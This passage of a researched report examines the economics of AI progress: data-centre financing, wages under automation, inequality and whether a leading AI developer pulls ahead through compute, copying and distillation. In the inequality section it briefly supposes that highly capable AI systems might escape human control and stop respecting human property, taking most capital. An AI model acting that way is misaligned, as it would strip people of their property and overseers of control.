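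Rapid progress in hardware can also make data centres harder to finance. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $41 billion, and roughly two thirds of that goes on chips and other computing equipment. Lenders need this equipment to hold its value, but better chips make the old ones obsolete sooner.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 showed that investors can change their minds quickly. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, and Reuters reported worries about financing and about the returns on AI spending. When share prices fall, a company that can pay for its chips from current income can keep buying them, but one that depends on new loans and share sales may have to stop, even if its models are improving as fast as before.

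### The effect on output so far

Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the buildout has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that went on imports, which add nothing to US output. Including the accompanying rise in share prices increases the estimated effect on GDP to about 0.6 percent.

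In Furman's simulation, if the buildout stopped and the gains in share prices disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. That would not be a recession, though Furman stresses that this is only one model.

These figures measure the effect of the spending, not of the AI it produces. Furman leaves out productivity gains from AI and describes the signs of them as "debatable and not large". The imports matter less for the loop than for US GDP, since a chip made in Taiwan can be used for the same research as one made in Arizona.

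Some AI spending has probably displaced other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of US GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Brainard (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy* that the AI sector's demand for capital raises financing costs for everyone else. When data centres displace other investment, building more of them may not make the economy grow any faster.

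The evidence on productivity is mixed. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the optimistic view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier AI investments. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI, and they found that most firms still use AI very little or not at all. This fits the survey in the last section, in which nine out of ten executives saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment.

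A rough calculation shows how far this is from the model's simulation. Compute grows about 3.3-fold a year and training efficiency about threefold, so AI labour could be growing as much as tenfold. If AI did 5 percent of the tasks in production and the labour share were 60 percent, output would rise each year by a factor of

10^(0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 1.07

or 7 percent from AI alone. Nothing like this has happened. Perhaps AI does far less than 5 percent of the tasks, or firms need years to put it to use. In either case the model could still be right about what happens later. But it's also what we'd expect if σ is below 1, in which case piling more AI labour onto the same tasks adds very little. Aggregate data can't yet separate these explanations. Data from individual firms might, if those that use ten times as much AI on the same tasks gain hardly any more than the rest.

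### Local resistance to data centres

Developers also need data centres to house the chips. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* report. That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine fell one House vote short of adopting a ban. New York later introduced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

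The disruption continued, though on a smaller scale. Opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). Cancellations doubled in the third quarter, halting an estimated $64 billion of planned investment (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

These totals may exaggerate the effect on compute, because a delayed project can still go ahead and a developer can move a blocked one elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* counts only formal bans and estimates that they are delaying 2.3 gigawatts of capacity. That is about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring online in 2027.

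At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, the $130 billion of projects disrupted in the first quarter would be about 3 gigawatts. If the $130 billion excludes computing equipment, the total would be closer to 10 gigawatts. Losing that much every quarter would noticeably slow the growth of compute, but a delay of a few months would matter much less. These figures could understate the effect of statewide moratoriums, because they leave out projects that moratoriums discourage developers from proposing.

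## What happens to wages and to the income of owners

Most people live mainly on wages, while the returns on chips, data centres and AI models go to their owners. How much income AI shifts from workers to owners depends on which tasks machines take over and how much employers will pay for the remaining work.

### Automation task by task

Economists usually study this with a task model, in which an economy produces its output by completing many different tasks. People can do all of them, machines can do some, and firms use whichever is cheaper. When machines take over a task, the people who did it compete for the remaining ones, which pushes pay down. But if the tasks are complements, more machine work also makes each hour of human work more valuable.

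In a simple example, an economy has ten equally important tasks, 100 workers and 150 machines. Machines and workers are equally productive at any task the machines can do. Output is ten times the harmonic mean of the work done on each task, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output.

| Stage | Tasks machines do | Machines | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
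|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 150 | 240 | 144 | 60% |
| Machines take over a sixth task | 6 | 150 | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| Investors build more machines | 6 | 600 | 455 | 331 | 73% |
| Machines take over every task | 10 | 600 | 700 | 100 | 14% |

At the start, each human task has 20 workers and each machine task has 30 machines, so human work is scarce and well paid. After machines take over a sixth task, every task has 25 workers or 25 machines, so human work is no longer scarce. Wages fall by almost a third even though output rises. Once there are 600 machines, human work is scarce again and wages more than triple. When machines can do every task, one more worker adds no more to output than one more machine would, and wages fall back to 100 while output reaches a record.

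The effect of automation therefore depends on how many machines there already are. If the economy had started with 600 machines, losing the sixth task would have raised total wages from 294 to 331. Trammell and Korinek show that when machines are plentiful, automating more tasks has the same effect as technology that makes workers more productive, because workers can concentrate on fewer tasks.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, fitted a similar model to economic data and assumed that machines would take over every task by a fixed date. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any work people can.) In the model, wages rose, then fell and stagnated at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise a robust result, but not the later fall. Past data can't show how productive a worker will be, relative to a machine, when machines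 can do everything.

New kinds of work could delay that point. Web development did not exist in 1980, and new occupations like it have partly offset the jobs lost to machines. But machines that match every underlying human ability could do the new tasks too.

### Total wages under full automation

Total wages are output multiplied by the labour share. If output is 100 and the labour share falls from 60 to 30 percent, total wages stay at 60 only if output doubles to 200. Owners' income would then rise from 40 to 140. Output takes about 35 years to double at 2 percent growth. If the labour share halved in ten years, output would have to grow by about 7 percent a year to keep total wages from falling.

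Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would almost certainly push the labour share towards zero, but that wages could rise or fall.

| Machines and workers | Scarce natural resources | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect substitutes | No | Falls towards zero | Rise rapidly |
| Perfect substitutes | No | Falls towards zero | Stagnate |
| Close but imperfect substitutes | Yes | Falls towards zero | Rise or fall |
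| Perfect substitutes | Yes | Falls towards zero | Fall towards zero |

They compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages eventually return to their previous level, once investors have built enough equipment for everyone. If the newcomers have different skills, existing workers as a group gain from trading with them, although the workers whose skills are most similar to the newcomers' may lose.

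Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages less favourable, because machines and workers compete for them. If 5 percent of income goes to natural resources and only machines improve, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers (σ) is below 20. If that share is 20 percent, σ has to be below 5 for wages to rise.

Robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the tools that people use. Suppose a 1 percent increase in equipment raises the output of people's work by a third of a percent. If robots and people are otherwise perfect substitutes, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do. If robots became 20 percent more productive every year, workers' technology would have to improve by more than 10 percent a year. Rapid self-improvement in AI could make wage growth harder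 to achieve unless it helped workers as much as robots.

If AI automated research but not production, the labour share would probably stay above zero, because firms would still need people to make things. Korinek and Suh find that even under full automation, automated research could make workers productive enough for wages to recover after an initial collapse. They expect scarce resources to eventually limit this effect.

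### Wages and the price of compute

Once AI can do a job, employers don't have to pay a person more than the AI would cost. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, builds a model on this point in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo assumes that AI can do any work given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. Wages then can't exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker.

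If replacing a bookkeeper took two chips that each rented for $3 an hour, the bookkeeper could earn at most $6 an hour. At today's prices, the limit would be much lower. Todd estimated that a chip renting for about $2 an hour could run ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so if each could do a whole job, the wage for that job could not exceed 20 cents an hour. But if AI could do that, firms would want far more chips, which would raise the price of chips and, with it, the limit on wages.

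People might keep doing some work, such as hospitality or live performance, because the economy can grow without more of it. The same limit on wages would still apply, since firms would automate the work if wages rose above it.

Despite this limit, total wages in Restrepo's model are never lower than they were before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce as much as they used to. In an efficient market, they would stay in the AI economy only if their work there was worth at least as much.

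Labour's share of income still approaches zero. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. If we value ten billion people at the compute needed to match their brains, labour's share could be at most 1 percent once the world had 10^28 to 10^30 operations a second. Reaching that level would take roughly 13 to 17 years if compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, but investment probably can't support that pace for so long.

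*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to Restrepo, doubts that workers' gains are so secure. A zone without AI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and minerals, a problem Restrepo acknowledges. Restrepo also compares wages with those in an economy that has no AI, so they could still fall from today's level. Wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

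Thompson and colleagues also expect the transition to be slow in some kinds of work. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, in which people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a 2025 note, similarly shows that if physical tasks need far more compute than mental ones, people could keep doing them for a long time, and the labour share would stay above zero.

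### Work that people want from people

Customers may also pay more for work because a person did it. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, calls such work the relational sector. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI-made one didn't change.

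The relational sector could include jobs in which machines do most of the work. An AI might handle a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, while patients pay extra to hear the result from a person. If people quickly got enough of everything machines could make, they might spend most of their income on human services, and the labour share could even rise.

Philip Trammell, who took part in the same interview, thinks the opposite is more likely because machines also make new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in 1400 might have expected people with plenty of yurts and yogurt to spend the rest of their money on singers, but people found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Imas and Trammell agree that theory can't settle this, and Imas points out that for most jobs, nobody has good data on how much extra customers would pay to have a human do the work.

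Human judgement might also remain valuable for checking AI's work. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of checking, not the cost of automation, limits growth. People who could check the work reliably might then earn high pay, but only while AI could not check it just as well.

### Less time to change jobs

All these results could apply however AI improves. Recursive self-improvement matters to workers mainly because it could bring the changes sooner.

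If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5 percent of an occupation's workers retire each year. Employers could halve the occupation over 20 years without layoffs by not replacing the workers who retire. If AI took over half the work in two years and demand didn't grow, only 5 percent would have retired, and another 45 percent would need new jobs. Cunningham and colleagues think the costs of such transitions probably rise with their speed. Some economists argue that this happened when competition from China hit American manufacturing.

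A slow transition can be painful too. US telephone companies gradually automated the work of their operators between 1920 and 1940. Most operators found other work, but at lower pay. Imas suspects that a slow "drip" of this kind may be among the worst outcomes politically, because a sudden jump in unemployment would at least produce an emergency response.

In Restrepo's model, the pattern of wage losses depends on whether compute or algorithms hold automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can cause a sudden drop in pay for the workers it replaces. Self-improving software could lead to either pattern, because it could make many tasks possible to automate before there are enough chips to do them, but it would also reduce the compute each task needs.

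Computers can check most programming and much of AI research, so programmers and AI researchers may be among the first to have most of their tasks automated. But this won't necessarily reduce researchers' pay at first.

In Benjamin Jones's model of research, the share of the budget that goes to people can't fall below the share of tasks that AI can't do. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the tasks at the same cost as people, so that people receive 10 percent of the budget. If AI then becomes 100 times cheaper and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, people's share rises to 53 percent, because the laboratory spends its savings on the tasks AI can't do. The share drops to zero only when AI can do those tasks as well. So far, frontier AI companies have kept hiring, and their total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

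### Who owns the capital

A falling labour share would matter less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42 percent own no shares.

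Poorer households also tend to own the wrong kind of capital to benefit from AI. About half the wealth of the poorest 50% of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house doesn't help build chips or robots, and part of its value comes from being near jobs that may disappear.

Workers with retirement accounts may own shares in large public companies, but they usually can't invest directly in private ones. Private firms held 19 percent of US corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote, up from 8 percent in 2000. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, but its earlier investors had already collected the gains from its years as a private company.

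### Would inequality keep growing?

Trammell and Patel go further and argue that full automation would make inequality grow almost without limit. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when capital needs workers, extra capital lowers its own return and raises wages, so the concentration of wealth corrects itself. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports the view that capital and labour have been complements, at least in the United States.

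If machines can do all the work, this correction disappears. Suppose one family starts out ten times as rich as another, and its wealth grows by 20 percent a year after spending, while the poorer family's grows by 15 percent. After 50 years, the richer family is about 84 times as rich as the other. Today the poorer family might catch up by founding a company or earning high salaries, but AI would do that work too. Inheritance would matter much more, because young people could no longer save from wages.

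Even if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They argue that only heavy taxes on capital, coordinated between countries, could prevent this rise in inequality.

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but thinks the assumptions are absurd. They require people to keep control of AI systems far more capable than they are, and those systems to respect human property indefinitely. If AI systems could own property, they might end up with most of the capital. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also finds it implausible that such powerful AI would remain under today's property laws.

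Other critics question whether inequality of wealth would do much harm. The economist Tom Holden argues that we should care about differences in what people consume, not in what they own. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a world in which everyone lived in abundance while a few people owned galaxies, but he acknowledges that great wealth can buy political power. In such a rich economy, a small tax could support everyone if someone still had the power to collect it.

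The essay's prediction also depends on the labour share falling to zero. Trammell himself said in the June interview that this "could go either way" even after full automation, depending on how much people want goods and services provided by other people.

The more cautious claim, that the first gains from AI would go mainly to people who are already rich, requires only that capital's share of income rises and that ownership stays roughly as it is.

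### The evidence on jobs so far

Economy-wide statistics show little sign of this yet. Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labour were still complements in 2025, and that any rise in capital's share was modest and probably had other causes.

The clearest effects are on young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. It compared workers in occupations with different exposure to AI, and controlled for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a general hiring freeze. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Experienced workers saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting people. Pay changed much less than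 employment.

An August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues extends the data to June 2026. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is now 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The figure measures the gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For example, if both groups started at 100 and employment in less exposed occupations grew to 110, employment in exposed occupations would be about 89. The study also finds no widespread job losses across the economy.

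Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to either older graduates or young people without a degree. They used a US government household survey and compared the groups so that they wouldn't attribute to AI a rise that was equal in all three. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed added almost two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

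Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a shop manager reduces employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely, which could point to causes other than AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues' earlier result held when they left those occupations out.

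French data also suggest that employers are adjusting mainly through hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 analysis for the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. An occupation can shrink this way without layoffs, with most of the harm falling on people who haven't started their careers.

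All this evidence is about the use of AI, and almost none of it is about self-improvement. The gap for young American workers had reached 16 percent by September 2025, before the period when, METR found, Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast. Faster progress since then may have contributed to the latest increase, but the gap has widened steadily. Firms may still be learning to use older models, in which case any effect of the recent acceleration on jobs would come later.

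## Whether the leading AI developer pulls away from its rivals

The number of companies supplying AI labour depends partly on whether a small lead in AI research grows into a large one. That number matters much more for who controls AI than for wages, since cheap AI labour would affect wages whether one company supplied it or ten.

### The 2008 debate

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether a leading AI developer would pull away from its rivals on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that uses its own tools to make better ones and keeps the best to itself until it can outcompete much of the world economy. He doubted that any company could do this, because good tools depend on many other people's inventions and useful ideas tend to leak. Farming and industry both raised growth enormously, but no single village or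 factory kept the gains.

Hanson thought that whether the leading AI project pulled away from its rivals depended on how much projects would trade with and learn from one another. He also expected an intelligent machine to need more knowledge than one team could build alone.

Yudkowsky thought that whether the leading developer pulls away depended on how strongly each improvement led to further improvements. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each atom that splits causes, on average, slightly less than one other atom to split, and keeps growing if the average is slightly more than one. Two projects that look almost equally advanced could therefore have very different futures if only one has crossed that threshold.

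Yudkowsky's threshold resembles the condition that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The leaks and trade that Hanson describes correspond to how fast knowledge spreads between developers. A simple model can include both.

### How a constant delay becomes a larger gap

Suppose one developer reaches every level of algorithmic efficiency exactly four months after the leader. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as it does at the start of the example from Chan and colleagues, the leader is ahead by a factor of

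2^(4/4.5) ≈ 1.9

If progress becomes ten times faster, efficiency doubles every 0.45 months. The same four-month delay then puts the leader ahead by a factor of

2^(4/0.45) ≈ 470

This is only an illustration. It assumes that the delay stays at four months, that the faster pace has already lasted that long, and that both developers have the same compute.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so a 470-fold lead would not make the leader's model 470 times as capable. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, a follower four months behind would trail by 4 points at today's pace and by 40 points at ten times that pace. Epoch AI gives the first GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 126 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, a score of 158. A four-month delay could therefore leave the follower further behind than the 32 points gained in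 those three years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord also argues, without giving numbers, that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### With and without copying

The next table applies examples from earlier sections to two developers that have the same compute and have fully automated software research. The follower starts four months after the leader. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before when r is 0.7, and 24 percent less time when r is 1.39. In the last three rows, the follower can copy each of the leader's improvements after one month.

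| Copying | r | Leader's advantage after 4 months | After 12 months | After 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| None | 1 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| None | 1.39 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 17 times |
| After one month | 0.7 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| After one month | 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| After one month | 1.39 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |

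If r is below 1, the leader slows down first, so the follower closes most of the gap without copying anything. If r is above 1, the leader speeds up first and pulls away. After 17 months the leader is improving about ten times as fast as at the start, but its advantage is 17-fold, well short of 470-fold, because it has only just reached that pace.

Copying greatly reduces the leader's advantage, but the advantage still grows when r is above 1. A leader whose efficiency doubles every two weeks doubles it twice in the month a follower takes to copy. To keep the advantage at 1.2 times, the follower would have to copy in about three days by month 17. This may be possible, since AI could speed up copying too.

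### Unequal compute

Most followers have less compute than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more.

A lasting shortage of compute is worse for a follower than a late start, even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and two developers automate their research on the same day, but the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and so makes discoveries a tenth as fast. If neither copies the other, the leader's software is about 5 times as efficient as the follower's after 17 months and 12 times as efficient after three years. In this model, the ratio would approach 215.

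More compute also lets a developer test more ideas and gain more from methods like the transformer that work best in very large training runs. A shortage of chips, though, gives a developer a strong reason to look for efficient methods and take risks on unusual ones. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has produced several influential methods this way. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed many of the most important innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models. It thinks developers with little compute are unlikely to innovate faster than those with a lot.

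Automating AI research could increase this advantage. The leader can run more copies of a better model on its own research, which could widen its lead in capability even if its lead in compute stays the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains up to then were perhaps noticeable but not decisive. Anthropic has since handed much more of its research to AI. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

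### Secret methods and private models

A developer can also extend its lead by giving rivals less to learn from. It can stop publishing its methods. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report suggest that the company considers even general information about its progress valuable to competitors. A developer can keep its best model for its own research, so rivals can't study the model or train on its answers, and may not know what level of performance is possible.

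A developer that keeps a model private gives up the revenue from selling it. A company that depends on customers to pay for its chips may not be able to do this for long. But a private model becomes more valuable as it does more of the developer's research. If it could double the pace of a laboratory's progress, a few months of exclusive use might be worth more than the lost sales.

Nobody has published a measurement of how many months internal models are ahead of released ones. We know there is a gap because METR had data on newer Anthropic models that the public could not use. A comparison of public models can therefore miss part of the leader's advantage. If the leader holds its models back for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, a measured delay of four months means a true delay of seven. If both hold their models back for three months, the true delay is still four.

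### How rivals catch up

Copying a result usually takes fewer resources than finding it, because the first developer has already tried the approaches that failed. A rival that could copy every method perfectly could skip the experiments. If experiments take 90 percent of a developer's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, such a rival could keep up with a tenth of that compute.

Real copying is much less efficient than this. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. But some imitation has been fast. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers, including DeepSeek, followed within months. They had learned from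 o1, among other things, that the approach worked. Epoch AI guesses that DeepSeek's R1 model used about a tenth of o1's training compute.

Researchers also spread knowledge when they change jobs. They can tell a new employer which ideas failed, something published papers rarely mention. But researchers move to the leading developer as well as away from it, and the richest companies can usually pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Automation might also reduce how much knowledge spreads this way. If AI agents do most of the experiments, fewer people will know the details, and the company will own the records.

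The most useful shortcut for catching up is probably distillation, in which a developer asks a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. By comparison, about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models.

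Those other models came from Alibaba, which counts against Yudkowsky's view that AI systems with different designs would struggle to share what they had learned. Language models from different companies can learn from one another because they all produce text.

Distillation has limits. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 80 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. An Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters reached 73 percent after training on R1's outputs, but one with 1.5 billion reached only 29 percent. A model trained this way may do well on a few benchmarks and poorly elsewhere. It still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but not a tenfold one.

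Open-weight models let followers skip even more of the work by starting from a finished model. But the leader can also start from these models and learn from any methods released with them. The supply of open models depends on companies' willingness to release them. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but in April 2026 the company released its Muse Spark model without the weights.

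A follower that copies a method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months. At today's pace, the leader's efficiency improves about 1.6-fold in that time. At ten times that pace, it would improve about a hundredfold. But the leader also has to train its models, so it could sustain that pace only by finding faster ways to improve them, which followers could eventually copy too.

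### Current estimates of the delay

Researchers usually measure the delay by taking a follower's new model, finding the earliest leading model that scored as well, and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with an index that combines several hard benchmarks. Zhipu AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, however, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

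scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking method from a forward-looking gap, which we can think of as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if the follower repeats the leader's path at the same speed. The forward-looking gap could be much longer if the leader has just made an unusually large advance. Nobody can measure it until the follower reaches that level.

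Government institutes run their own tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model has to break into. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and withheld two from developers so that a model could not have trained on the answers. Epoch AI collects its own estimates for several kinds of skill in *Open-weight models*.

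| Source | Skill | Follower | Date of estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best open-weight models | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best open-weight models | May 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | Overall | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Open-weight models | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
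| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight models | September 2026 | About 7 months |

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates for open-weight models and for Chinese models largely describe the same companies.

The estimates are less precise than they look. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, and compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. The lag in months depends heavily on which older model counts as a match, and the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score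 five months earlier, but the top of Kimi's interval is above GPT-5.5's score.

Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer than they are, because developers can tune their models to the tests. *How far behind are open models* found a gap almost twice as large on private benchmarks. At that ratio, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would become nearly eight, about the same as CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4. But private testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and part of the difference could come from hosts running them badly.

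Percentages are even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. But percentage gaps shrink automatically as scores approach the maximum. If one model scores 98 percent on a test and another scores 95, the second is about 3 percent behind but makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

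### Signs that rivals are staying close

In spring 2026 the best public models from four large American developers had similar scores on Epoch AI's index.

| Developer | Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 |

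The whole range is about 4 points, slightly less than the effect of doubling training compute. These companies all have access to large amounts of compute, so each is more likely to keep up with the others than a developer with a tenth as much would be. New abilities also appeared at more than one company at once. Two models from April 2026, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed since it began testing.

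Some Chinese models have come close too. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a month after Anthropic released Fable 5. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. It contrasts them with DeepSeek's R1, which impressed investors in January 2025 but did almost no economically valuable work.

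The leading developer also has many rivals. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American developers but dozens of strong Chinese ones, with different companies at the front at different times. If one falls behind, another may take its place.

### Signs of a widening gap

Kimi K3 did much worse on harder tests. It solved only about 39 percent of the problems in the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The British and American institutes tested its ability to attack computer systems (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, with 41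 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best models managed to run code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

We would expect these mixed results if distillation saves the most compute on narrow skills. A follower can match the leader at popular tasks long before it matches the leader's general ability. None of these estimates directly measures the ability to do AI research, which matters most for recursive self-improvement.

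METR also estimated a greater recent acceleration for Anthropic alone (1.9 times) than for all developers together (1.4 times). This could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, although METR suggested other explanations. The spring scores can't rule out a growing lead, because they leave out internal models and the newest releases.

Chinese developers may also lose ground for reasons that have little to do with research. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they could fall up to nine months behind as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, suggested earlier in the year that the gap might already be widening.

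The measured delays have not changed much. Epoch AI's overall estimate rose from about three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, and its cyber estimate for October 2026 falls within the range AISI reported in July. But the gap in capability can widen even if the delay stays the same. If the leader now improves twice as fast as it did in 2025, a four-month delay represents the same gap in capability as an eight-month delay did then.

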